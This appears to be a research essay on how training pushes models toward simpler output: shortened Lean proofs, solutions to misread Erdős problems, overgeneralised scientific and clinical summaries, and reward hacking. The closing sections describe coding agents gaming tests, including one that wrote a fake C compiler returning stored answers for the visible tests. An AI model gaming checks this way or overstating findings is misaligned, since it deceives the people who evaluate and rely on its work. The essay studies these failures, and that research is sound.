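A shortened proof that Lean accepts scores the fraction of tokens removed, so cutting a proof from 200 tokens to 50 scores 0.75. Anything else scores 0, including a shorter proof that Lean rejects. The published formula reverses the subtraction, which would penalise every improvement, so it must be a misprint. Training then favours attempts that score above the average of eight attempts at the same proof.

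The effect of the training is clear on miniF2F. These are average reductions in length, measured after the linter has run:

| Model | One attempt | Best of 32 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.3% | 57.2% |
| 7-billion-parameter model before this training | 17.6% | 56.2% |
| After expert iteration | 49.0% | 72.3% |
| After reinforcement learning | 63.6% | 70.9% |

The first two models shortened proofs only because the researchers asked them to. Rewarding or selecting short proofs made a single attempt two to four times as effective. Reinforcement learning gave the best results on a single attempt, but it also made the model's attempts more alike, so the version trained only with expert iteration did slightly better with 32 attempts.

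The last component, *iterative shortening*, takes the shortest valid proof from a batch of attempts and gives it back to the model to shorten again. Gu and colleagues ran six rounds of 64 attempts and two of 1,024, using the expert-iteration version of the model. This shortened proofs by an average of 87% on miniF2F and 57% on PutnamBench. With many more attempts, it shortened four of Seed-Prover's olympiad proofs by an average of 49%.

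These figures average the percentage saved on each proof, so a short proof counts as much as a long one. The average length fell by less, from 334 tokens to 75 on miniF2F (78%) and from 1,468 to 811 on PutnamBench (45%), because long proofs were harder to shorten. The proof of the first olympiad problem was still 20,506 tokens long, down from 36,478.

The researchers started with machine-generated proofs and selected for brevity throughout, so the results don't show that imitating people makes a model's proofs shorter, or that ProofOptimizer's proofs are shorter than a person's. The shortened proofs could still affect what later models imitate. In a preliminary experiment, a model fine-tuned on them scored about 2% higher on miniF2F than one fine-tuned on the originals.

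### Two hundred and fourteen tokens or eleven

One miniF2F problem gives three equations:

$$3a + b + c = -3, \quad a + 3b + c = 9, \quad a + b + 3c = 19$$

The task is to prove that $abc = -56$. The original proof takes 214 tokens. It shows that $b = a + 6$ and $c = a + 11$, works out that $a$ is -4, $b$ is 2 and $c$ is 7, and multiplies them. ProofOptimizer's version takes 11:

```lean
have : a = -4 := by linarith
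subst_vars
nlinarith
```

The short proof finds $a$, substitutes the value and uses `nlinarith`, a tactic for nonlinear arithmetic, for the rest. An experienced Lean user might prefer this version because they don't need to be shown how to solve three simple equations. A student who wanted to know where -56 came from would probably prefer the original. The short proof never mentions that $b$ is 2 or $c$ is 7, and measured by token count, leaving those values out is only an improvement.

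### Short proofs that are slow to check

Shortening usually made proofs faster to check. Lean checked 114 of the 194 miniF2F proofs and 50 of the 75 PutnamBench proofs more than 10% faster than before. In both sets, more than a quarter of the proofs had a speedup of over 50%.

Some proofs became much slower to check. One problem asks for a proof that two positive whole numbers, $m$ and $n$, add up to at least 72 if their greatest common divisor is 8 and their least common multiple is 112. The original proof supposed that the sum was smaller and went through the possible values of $m$ up to 71. A quick arithmetic test ruled out all but two, so the proof tried values of $n$ only for those two. The shorter proof dropped the test and tried every pair, about 5,000 in all, which raised the checking time from 4.9 seconds to 74.6. In another case it rose from 0.9 seconds to 10.8.

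The missing test reduces only speed, like a missing `std::move` in C++, so a correctness check can't detect it. A maintainer who has to recheck a large library after every change might well want those tokens restored.

Changing the simplicity measure fixed this. Gu and colleagues repeated the iterative shortening on miniF2F but selected proofs by "heartbeats", Lean's count of how much computation a proof requires. None of the proofs became noticeably slower, and they were still 81% shorter on average. The slow proofs therefore came from counting only tokens, and avoiding them made the proofs only slightly longer.

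### Proving the wrong statement

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what its author intended. In *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of language models in formal mathematics, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) stress that a translation into a formal language can change the meaning of the original and still pass every check, and even have a proof.

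A single missing condition can be enough. Erdős problem 728, one of more than a thousand questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős that Thomas Bloom has collected on a website, concerns whole numbers for which

$$a!\,b! \text{ divides } n!\,(a+b-n)!$$

The problem is to determine how large $a + b - n$ can be. Without further restrictions, it can be arbitrarily large, because if $a = n$, both sides are $n!\,b!$ for any $b$. The problem is interesting only with a condition that rules this out, such as requiring $a$ and $b$ to be at most 99% of $n$. If a formal statement omitted that condition, Lean would accept the trivial proof.

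Something like this may have happened with Erdős problem 124. In November 2025, Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, proved it in Lean without human help. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, Nguyễn (2025) asked other Lean users whether this was a big deal. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that somebody first had to confirm that the statement was right, and noted that the proof was very short for an interesting open problem.

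Bloom then explained that Erdős had asked two versions of the question. The harder one is in a 1996 paper with three co-authors. The easier one, which Aristotle solved, is in two problem collections from 1997, where Erdős may have left out a condition by mistake. Bloom calls this "pure speculation" and mentions weak evidence against it. If Erdős and his co-authors had known the easy argument, they would probably have included it in the 1996 paper, but the paper doesn't contain it. Either way, Aristotle correctly proved something Erdős had written, but its proof appears to settle nothing about the harder version.

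### Seven hundred problems

Google DeepMind has measured how often this happens. In December 2025, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, gave 700 Erdős problems that the website listed as open to Aletheia, a research system based on Gemini Deep Think. Aletheia wrote its solutions in ordinary mathematical language, and its own verifier picked out 212 as potentially correct. Mathematicians then graded these by hand. They found 12 too ambiguous to judge, which left 200:

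| Result | Solutions |
|---|---:|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but only on an unintended reading | 50 |
| Correct on the intended reading | 13 |

Almost four in five of the correct solutions answered a different question from the one Erdős intended. Of the 13 that answered the intended question, 8 were for problems whose solutions were already in the literature.

A formal proof would have exposed the 137 flawed solutions, but not the 50 that answered an unintended reading of the problem. Most of these readings came from terms with more than one accepted meaning, and the researchers hadn't given Aletheia the website's explanations of which meaning it uses. In other cases, the website or Erdős had left something out. For problem 75, the website had accurately copied the wording from one of Erdős's papers, but that wording was flawed. Aletheia's solution was correct and not trivial,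 and the researchers discovered the flaw in the wording only after consulting outside experts.

Aletheia could have produced these numbers without searching for easy readings. Suppose 70 of the 700 problems have an easy unintended reading, and a system solves 70% of those but only 2% of the other 630. It would produce 49 unintended solutions and about 13 intended ones, very close to the real counts. Any process that tries many hard problems and keeps the successes will collect the badly stated ones. More capable systems should solve more problems as intended, so the proportions from late 2025 are a poor guide to current models, but badly stated problems will still be among the easiest to solve.

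### Gaming, literal reading or a service

Literal reading is a more convincing explanation of these 50 solutions than specification gaming. They look like gaming because they satisfy the problem as written but not as its author meant it. But a prover that receives only a Lean statement has no other version to work on, and Aletheia didn't have the definitions that would have shown which reading was intended.

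When a system solves an easier problem than the one intended, one way to tell whether it misunderstood is to state the intended problem clearly and see whether it can solve that. This happened with Erdős problem 728. Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, recounts that the website's wording was vague and that the first AI proof, on January 4, settled only one reading. Participants in the website's forum agreed on what Erdős had probably meant and counted the proof as a partial result. The next day, Kevin Barreto, who was operating the systems, asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could handle that version. It could, and by January 6 Aristotle had turned the new argument into a Lean proof. This is only one case, but the system solved the intended problem once someone stated it clearly, so the first proof looks much more like a misunderstanding than an attempt to get away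 with something easier.

Reading a problem literally is still a fault in some cases. A mathematician who found a two-line answer to a problem that Erdős thought worth publishing would suspect that the problem was misworded and say so. A system that presents the answer without this warning leaves someone else to check the wording. Feng and colleagues say the longest and most arduous part of their project was finding out whether solutions were already in the literature and whether they addressed the intended problem.

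There is also a good case that these solutions help, because an unexpectedly easy proof is an efficient way for everyone working on a problem to learn that it is missing a condition. Feng and colleagues plan to propose corrected statements for the 50 problems. In the discussion of problem 124, Joseph Myers suggested that people who test AI on collections of formal conjectures should report the faulty statements they uncover alongside the successes and failures.

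Whether a literal solution helps therefore depends largely on how somebody presents it. An author would welcome the proof as a report of an error but wouldn't accept it as a solution. Announcing it as the solution to a famous open question would mislead people, even though every line of the proof is correct.

### What mathematicians want besides brevity

A very short proof isn't always a sign of a bad statement. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than $n$, more slowly than $n^{1+\varepsilon}$ for any fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. In 2026, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample with an argument a few pages long. This time the statement was the intended one, and Erdős had offered $500 for a proof or disproof.

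Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) published a shorter version of the proof, along with their individual reactions, in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. In this case, people simplified the model's work. The model had built its construction from many prime numbers, and after reading it, Will Sawin realised that one prime was enough. The paper describes the original argument as "unnecessarily subtle".

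The mathematicians valued brevity partly for practical reasons. Victor Wang writes that the short argument made checking relatively smooth, and that people might have been less willing to spend time on the details of a longer one. In Lean, the kernel does that checking, so this reason to want a short proof is weaker.

They also wanted the proof to explain something. Bloom's test for an AI-generated proof is whether it teaches us anything new about the problem, which a token count can't measure. He gave this one a qualified yes because it showed that number theory has more to offer this area than people had suspected. But he thought some specialists might be disappointed that it introduced no powerful new geometric tools.

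Timothy Gowers describes a measure that comes closer to this, which he calls "Kolmogorov complexity modulo experts". It asks how much help an expert would need to reconstruct the proof. If the shortest useful set of hints takes $k$ bits and the expert then needs time $t$, the complexity is roughly

$$2^k + t$$

The first term grows so quickly because an expert without a hint could try all $2^k$ possible hints. "Look for a counterexample" might take only one bit, although Gowers would count it as more here because hardly anyone expected the conjecture to be false. By this measure, the 214-token and 11-token proofs that $abc = -56$ are about equally simple, since no expert needs a hint for either. The measure is informal, and Gowers lists several problems with it, but it is based on the ideas in a proof rather than the amount of text.

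Some parts of a mathematical paper matter even though the proof is valid without them. Melanie Matchett Wood points out that the model's paper didn't properly cite closely related earlier work. She wants mathematicians to agree on how to acknowledge such influences, and to preserve a high level of human understanding as they use AI more. Feng and colleagues argue that people should always write mathematics papers themselves, even when AI-generated mathematics is entirely correct, because only people can take responsibility for the exposition and the attributions.

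Mathematicians also want arguments they can use again. After Aristotle proved Erdős problem 728, Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle again to simplify the Lean proof. Sothanaphan then worked with ChatGPT to turn the simplified proof into a readable one, with explanations and references to earlier work. Within a week of the original proof, AI systems had also solved problems 729 and 401, and mathematicians noticed that variations of the same argument would solve both. Sothanaphan extracted a more general theorem from the argument, and all three solutions follow from it.

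## Simpler summaries

Summaries are harder to judge than programs or proofs because a summary is supposed to leave things out. A missing detail is a fault only if it was important enough to include, and no test suite or proof checker can determine that.

The right way to test whether models simplify more than people do is to compare a model's summary with a person's summary of the same article, ideally written for the same readers and at the same length. In imitation training, the article is the task and the human summary is the demonstration. Comparing the model's summary with the article doesn't show whether the model simplifies more, because a human summary would also be shorter and plainer than the article.

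### How a shorter sentence makes a broader claim

Suppose researchers test a blood-pressure drug for 12 weeks on 400 people, all of them over 60. Here are four ways to report the result:

| Sentence | Words | What it covers |
|---|---:|---|
| In this sample of adults over 60, the drug lowered blood pressure over 12 weeks. | 15 | The participants, during the trial |
| In adults over 60, the drug lowered blood pressure over 12 weeks. | 12 | Arguably all adults over 60, for 12 weeks |
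| The drug lowered blood pressure over 12 weeks. | 8 | Arguably anyone, for 12 weeks |
| The drug lowers blood pressure. | 5 | Anyone, for any length of time |

Each sentence is shorter than the one above it and makes a stronger claim. The last may be true, but the trial has no data on younger people. Leaving out the age group matters little to a doctor treating a 70-year-old, but one treating a 30-year-old might prescribe the drug in the mistaken belief that the trial supports it. Like the -999 filter, the words "adults over 60" are there to prevent an error.

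A summary can broaden a claim without shortening it, for example by changing "lowered" to "lowers". It can also leave out details such as the name of the hospital without making the claim much broader. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) reports that when models rewrote texts, the statements became more certain even when the length barely changed, so pressure to be brief can't be the whole cause. Automatic scores for similarity of meaning stayed high despite this change, so they are a poor substitute for a proof checker.

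### Comparing models with expert summarisers

Peters and Chin-Yee's *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) provides the most direct evidence on broadened claims. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, LLaMA and DeepSeek. Most were summaries of 200 abstracts, half from medical journals such as *The Lancet* and half from general science journals such as *Nature*.

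The researchers classed a text's conclusions as *generalised* if its reported results included at least one of the following, and as *restricted* otherwise:

- a *generic*, which is a present-tense statement about a whole category with no number or word such as "many", for example "parental warmth is protective";
- a result in the present tense instead of the past;
- a recommendation to act, such as advice to use a treatment.

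Two researchers did the coding, and a third, who didn't know where the texts came from, checked 100 of them and mostly agreed.

Some of these changes are as small as a change of tense, but readers do seem to notice them. In one DeepSeek summary, bariatric surgery "is associated" with fewer cancers, where the abstract had "was associated". In a survey reported in *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), participants rated past-tense conclusions about a third of a point lower than generics on a five-point scale of how widely the conclusions applied.

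Other changes removed much more. One abstract reported that weekly dulaglutide at either of two doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease, omitting the doses, the 26 weeks, the placebo and the lack of effect on body mass index.

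Peters and Chin-Yee compared model and human summaries of 100 full-length medical articles. The human summaries came from *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts summarise new research for other experts. GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek produced 600 summaries of the same articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' summaries, and 6.72 times as high as in the articles. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles on this measure.

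### Reading the odds ratios

The *odds* of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$, and an *odds ratio* divides one group's odds by another's:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_2/(1-p_2)}$$

An odds ratio approximates how many times as common an outcome is only when the outcome is rare. The paper's abstract describes its odds ratio of 4.85 for generalised conclusions as "nearly five times more likely", but the difference could be much smaller. If 30% of the experts' summaries had one, their odds would be 0.43 and the models' odds would be 2.08. That means 68% of the models' summaries would have one, a little over twice as many.

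The combined figure also hides large differences between models. The published coefficients give an odds ratio relative to the experts of about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo with a known temperature setting, 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek.

The analysis also doesn't adjust for length. One broad claim puts a summary in the generalised group, so a summary that reports more results is more likely to end up there. Suppose writers are equally careful, and every result they report has a 20% chance of being too broad. A summary with two results then has a 36% chance of containing a broad one, and a summary with six has a 74% chance, which gives an odds ratio of 5. Length could therefore account for part of the gap with *Journal Watch*. It doesn't explain the gap with the articles well, because they are much longer than any summary.

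### Asking for accuracy, and newer models

Telling a model not to introduce inaccuracies made things worse. It raised the odds of a generalised conclusion by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.11 to 3.26. These are the percentages of 100 medical abstracts, and of the models' summaries of them, with a generalised conclusion:

| Text | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
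| Original abstracts | 20% | |
| Claude 2 | 19% | |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Peters and Chin-Yee compare the effect of the accuracy request to telling someone not to think of a pink elephant, but they haven't tested whether the comparison holds. They tried only one wording of the request, so a more specific one, such as "keep the age range and the past tense", might work better.

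The six newer models, in the lower part of the table, generalised more on average than the four older ones. The models may not be the only cause of this difference, because Peters and Chin-Yee used the older ones through a programming interface and most of the newer ones through public websites, where the temperature and any hidden instructions are unknown. They also recommend Claude, because its summaries didn't differ significantly from the abstracts. That seems too generous to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which doubled the share of generalised conclusions, an increase that narrowly missed statistical significance.

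At temperature zero, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. The careful wording may often be the most probable one, and sampling may then occasionally produce a broad claim instead. In the sensor example, by contrast, a low temperature could remove a filter that most programmers wanted.

All of these models are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison on models from 2026. The survey by Peters and colleagues included ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, but it tested their choice of wording, not their summaries. Asked for the best way to report a statistically significant, medium-sized effect, 64% of people preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and only 6% chose "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the second wording 52% of the time, so at least one newer model still favoured an unqualified claim that most people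 would avoid. DeepSeek usually chose the first.

### What readers prefer

Readers often like model summaries anyway. In *Can Large Language Model Summarizers Adapt to Diverse Scientific Communication Goals?*, Fonseca and Cohen (2024) showed graduate students three summaries of the same paper, one from a human peer review and one each from LLaMA-2 and GPT-3.5. The model summaries received 83% of the votes for best summary. The researchers had matched the average lengths to within about a token, which rules out a simple preference for longer or shorter text.

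The 83% is less impressive than it sounds, because models wrote two of the three summaries in each set and would have received 67% of the votes by chance. There were only 30 sets, and the judges agreed with one another little more than chance would predict. They saw the paper's abstract but not the paper, and picked the best alternative to that abstract. This may have favoured the models, which reused far more of the paper's wording than the human reviewers did. It also meant that the judges couldn't tell whether a summary had lost a qualifier that appears only in the full paper.

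*From complexity to clarity* (Markowitz, 2024) compared the abstracts of *PNAS* papers with the plain-language statements published alongside them. The human-written statements were only slightly simpler than the abstracts, and the difference was more than twice as large for GPT-4's versions. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers from other scientific fields found a model's simplified version easier to understand in 73 of 92 judgments. The model had replaced some technical terms, such as "NP-hard", with looser paraphrases. These help readers who don't know the terms, but those readers are also the least able to notice the lost precision.

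Models don't always write more simply, though. *Not too long do read* (2025) found that models' very short summaries varied enormously in length, and that some were harder to read than the abstracts.

### Imitating summaries and training on preferences

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) shows how much the training method can matter. The researchers worked with Reddit posts whose writers had added their own short summaries. They fine-tuned some models to imitate those summaries and trained others further by reinforcement learning from human feedback.

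Even when the imitating model had about 13 billion parameters, people preferred its summaries to the original writers' 43% of the time. They preferred the summaries of a model a tenth of that size, trained on preferences, to the writers' 61% of the time. The judges therefore found the imitating model's summaries slightly worse than the demonstrations and the preference-trained model's summaries better.

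The preference-trained models also wrote longer summaries, and judges may reward length for its own sake. Adjusting for length lowered the score of a larger model, with 6.7 billion parameters, by about five percentage points, but its summaries still beat the human ones about 65% of the time. Its biggest advantage was covering the important points of the post. So in this case, training on preferences moved the model away from its demonstrators by making its summaries include more.

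The judges could read the whole post in about a minute and see what a summary had missed, but few people who rate summaries of medical trials will read the trial. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that such raters may favour confident, widely applicable answers, and that models learn to provide them. This is plausible but untested. Stiennon and colleagues did find that optimising too hard for the reward model's score eventually produced summaries that people liked less, so a rising reward doesn't guarantee that readers are better off.

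### What clinical summaries leave out

Hospital discharge summaries are a better test of omissions, because doctors judge them and the next doctor relies on them. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compared summaries written by physicians and by a model for 100 hospital stays. Twenty-two physicians, who didn't know which were which, rated them about equal in overall quality and had no clear preference. The model's summaries scored higher for concision (4.01 against 3.70 out of 5) and lower for comprehensiveness (3.72 against 4.13). They averaged 2.91 errors each, against 1.82 for the physicians' summaries, and most of the difference came from omissions. The potential for harm was low for both, though higher for the model's summaries.

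*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini et al., 2026) found a similar pattern in 292 pairs of summaries from a Dutch hospital. GPT-4o's summaries were less complete but more concise than the physicians', and both sets had a median total score of 14 out of 15. The total is misleading because one deletion can lower the completeness score and raise the concision score. The loss is clearer in the trust ratings. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries but only 85.3% of the model's, and both rejected nine of the model's and none of the physicians'.

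Twenty of the model's summaries scored 2 or less out of 5 for completeness. Ten of these lacked part of the clinical course and nine lacked part of the patient's management plan. The true number of serious omissions could be higher, since the reviewers didn't have the full medical records to check against.

The lengths of the summaries may also be a sign of drift. Physicians wrote an average of 204 words with a standard deviation of 114, while the model wrote an average of 124 with a standard deviation of 19. The model's longest summary was 176 words, and the physicians' longest was 966. If complicated patients need longer summaries, a model that writes about the same amount for everyone will leave out more of what matters about those patients. However, the software company instructed the model to omit routine details, and its instructions may have encouraged a standard length. Some of the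 variation in the physicians' summaries probably reflects their own habits rather than their patients' needs.

Omissions also seem to be a bigger problem than invented facts. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians who reported inaccuracies in a summarising tool mentioned missing or confusing information more often than fabrications. Standard ratings can miss this kind of fault. *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026) found only a small gap between models and experts on rating scales, but in written comments the specialists said the models' summaries often lacked clinical relevance and depth.

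People also leave important details out of summaries. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, one reviewer preferred the physician's summary because it included a resistant infection that could explain the patient's abdominal pain. Another preferred the model's summary because the physician had left out a history of irregular heartbeat in a patient who had fallen.

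A summary can also keep a diagnosis but lose the doubt about it, as when "possible pneumonia" becomes "pneumonia". *Possible or Definite?* (2026) proposes separate measures for how often a summary keeps the original uncertainty, weakens it, removes it, or adds more. Counting both added and lost doubt is useful because random carelessness should produce some of each.

### Copying people who overgeneralise

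Human science writers overgeneralise too, so a model that does it may be imitating them. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* quotes Peters saying that even experts do this, for example by extending results from Western samples to everybody. Training data also include press releases and news stories, whose writers have more reason to exaggerate than *Journal Watch*'s writers do. The odds ratio of 4.85 therefore shows that the models were less careful than a group of experts, but they may not have been less careful than their demonstrators.

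A model can also repeat exaggeration from the text it simplifies. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) studied *spin*, which is wording that makes a treatment look better than its results justify. When 22 models simplified abstracts that contained spin, their versions tended to contain it too. The models failed to correct the source, but a faithful human summariser might have kept the spin too.

But copying from the source can't explain claims that are broader than the source. Peters and Chin-Yee's counts for the 100 medical abstracts show how much each model's wording depended on the original. With the plain request, LLaMA 3.3 wrote a generalised summary for 89% of the 80 abstracts with restricted conclusions and 90% of the 20 with generalised ones, so whether it generalised had almost nothing to do with whether the abstract did. The figures were 60% and 85% for ChatGPT-4o, and 18% and 85%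 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which mostly followed the original.

LLaMA's pattern fits drift but doesn't prove it. The original authors may have been more cautious than necessary, and LLaMA's demonstrators may have ignored their sources as thoroughly as the model did. Still, as with code length, the wide gap between models makes later training a more likely cause than copying the demonstrators.

Demonstrators might not endorse this broadening even if they sometimes do it themselves. Only 6% of respondents to the 2026 survey thought the bare generic was the best way to report a finding, although scientists often write generics in their papers. Eisenstadt (2025) reports in *can chatgpt help science writers* that the press team at the journal *Science*, who are professional summarisers, tested whether ChatGPT Plus could write in their house style and concluded that the results did not meet their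 standards.

The human baseline is also changing. *SciZoom* (2026) found that words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% less frequent in abstracts on machine learning and language processing after language models came into use. If researchers are using models to write those abstracts, newer models may be learning from older ones to leave out caution, and comparing model summaries with recent "human" text would understate how much caution has been lost.

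A cleaner test would use writers whose habits are known. Researchers could prepare two versions of an article about the blood-pressure trial. In one, earlier trials have found the same benefit in younger adults, so the age limit hardly matters. In the other, the drug has made younger adults faint. Several science writers would summarise many such pairs. A model fine-tuned on some of their summaries would then summarise the remaining articles at the same length.

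Suppose the writers leave out the age limit in 50% of summaries when it hardly matters and 10% when it does, and the two cases are equally common. They then leave it out of 30% of summaries overall. A model that copies them well should show roughly the same 50% and 10% rates at a temperature of 1. If it leaves the limit out 30% of the time in both cases, it has drifted, because it has learned how often to cut but not when. If it leaves the limit out 80% of the time when it hardly matters and 10% when it does, it is cutting more than the writers do but only where little is lost, and they might well be pleased. Repeating the test after preference training would show whether the raters had changed the pattern.

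## Solutions that exploit the test

A model can also leave out part of a solution because it can pass the test without that part. Researchers usually call this kind of specification gaming *reward hacking* when the specification supplies a training reward or a score. Almost any code with a bug that the tests miss could count as satisfying the specification but not its author, so separating gaming from an honest omission requires a more exact definition.

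### A score and what it stands for

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the *true reward*, which measures what people want, from the *proxy reward*, which stands in for it. For the sensor function, the true reward might be the share of real sensor lists it averages correctly, and the proxy reward might be the share of tests it passes.

A *policy* is a way of acting, such as always writing a particular function, and $J(\pi)$ is the average reward of policy $\pi$. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are two available policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

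$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the score and makes the real result worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which all matter equally to its owner. If the proxy reward counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. This reversal makes the pair of rewards, the proxy and the owner's, hackable. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal is possible, because the kitchen is never worth more to the owner than either of the counted rooms. But the robot can still earn the full proxy reward without ever cleaning the kitchen.

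The -999 filter is like the kitchen example. When [10, 12, 14] is the only test, the proxy gives the better and worse functions the same score, and a tie doesn't count as hackable.

With a slightly different test list, the proxy and the true reward rank the solutions in opposite orders. Suppose the tests are [10, 12, 14] and an empty list, for which the function should return `None`. The filtered function passes the first test but crashes on the second because it divides by zero. A function that stores only those two answers passes both tests but gets almost every other list wrong. The proxy therefore ranks it above the filtered function, which has the higher true reward.

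Rewards are usually hackable. Skalse and colleagues prove that if every random mixture of actions is available, any two rewards are hackable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. So we learn very little from finding that a test suite is hackable. It means that some change in policy would raise the test score while lowering the true reward, but a given model may never have made that change.

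*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking by comparing the trained policy with a *base policy*, which in one of its examples is typical human driving. A policy optimised for the proxy is reward hacking if its true reward is lower than the base policy's.

For raw sensor data, the base policy could be the model that imitates 100 programmers and includes the filter 40% of the time. If reinforcement learning with a small length penalty reduces that rate to zero, the model is reward hacking, even though 60 of the programmers wrote the same functions. The weakness of this definition is that it uses averages. If the base model solves 50% of its tasks, and the trained model solves 70% and cheats on the other 30%, the true reward has gone up, so the cheating doesn't count as reward hacking.

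### When the one-line mean is gaming

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) describes reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. The one-line mean fits this description if the data are raw and no test contains a -999. But the programmers who forgot about -999 weren't trying to exploit the tests, and neither is a model that copies them.

For an omission to be gaming, the code has to depend on the test instead of the task. Sometimes you can see this in the code itself:

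```python
def average(readings):
    return 12
```

This function is correct only for lists whose mean is 12. If the test changes to [10, 12, 17], whose mean is 13, the function fails, while the one-line mean still passes.

In other cases the code looks innocent, but the model's choice of what to write depends on the tests. Suppose a model knows that the readings are raw and that -999 marks a failed measurement. It writes the filter when the tests include a -999, and the one-line mean when they don't. That is gaming, even though the one-line function is identical to the one a forgetful programmer would write. This comparison works only if the model already knows about -999. Otherwise it might have learned from the extra test that missing values exist, and adding a filter would be a sensible response to new information.

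Reading a badly worded specification literally isn't necessarily gaming it either, as with the easier version of Erdős problem 124. Whether it counts as gaming depends partly on what other information the model had about what was intended.

An evaluator and a user can also want different things from the same answer. NIST, the US standards agency, describes agents that solve an evaluation task using information they would not have in the setting the evaluation imitates. If an agent finds the developers' own patch for a bug and submits it, the test no longer measures its ability, though a user who only wanted the bug fixed might be very happy with the result.

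### Features that only work separately

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure gaming on 30 large programming tasks, with reference programs ranging from about 1,500 lines for a JSON parser to 110,000 lines for an operating-system kernel. Coding agents received a written specification and a set of visible tests, most of which checked one feature at a time, and could revise their code repeatedly. Hidden tests combined the same features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test would do both in a single query.

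The measure is the difference between the two pass rates:

$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

Most agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The gap between the two scores tended to be larger on larger tasks. Its 90th percentile, the level that only a tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program. The fit is weak, and size explains only about a fifth of the variation ($R^2$ = 0.21). The trend is also based on the size of the reference program, not the agent's, so it can't show whether agents that write shorter programs game the tests more.

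When Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs, they found that deliberate exploits were rare and that features much more often failed to work together. One database passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the agent had written a separate routine for each kind of query and the routines didn't share information about the tables. They say this isn't deliberate reward hacking, but it still adds to the gap they measure.

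Incomplete solutions could explain much of the gap. Suppose each feature works 95% of the time and faults are independent. A test of one feature then passes 95% of the time, but a test that combines five passes only 77% of the time. This 18-point gap would appear even if the agent made no attempt to exploit the tests. Weaker models also had larger gaps than stronger ones, as we would expect if combining features is just hard.

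In one experiment, the researchers added tests of combined features to the visible set. If agents had been neglecting combinations because nothing checked them, this should have closed the gap. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 for the SQL database, but that task has only 11 hidden tests, so the improvement amounts to about three tests. For the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points. On several other tasks it barely changed, which suggests that the agents couldn't make the features work together even when they had a reason to.

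A gap can appear even in a program whose developers never used the visible tests. Claude Opus 4.6 had written a 186,000-line C compiler under human supervision, using a different, well-known test suite. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of its hidden ones. Almost all of the difference came from the compiler accepting invalid programs, such as ones that define the same variable twice. The suite used in its development checked only that valid programs ran correctly.

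Rejecting invalid code is a protective step, like the -999 filter. The compiler failed to do this in many cases, and its developers' tests didn't check for it. An honest oversight would explain this as well as gaming would. So I think the SpecBench gap measures how far visible tests overstate a program's quality, and gaming is one of several contributors.

### Cheats can be short or long

One agent on the C compiler task clearly cheated. It wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that recognised the visible test programs and returned stored answers without compiling anything. The program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

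Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. If we take the hidden tests as the true reward, the two programs show exactly the reversal in Skalse and colleagues' definition. The search procedure around the model kept whichever program had the higher visible score, so it chose the cheat over the genuine compiler without any further training.

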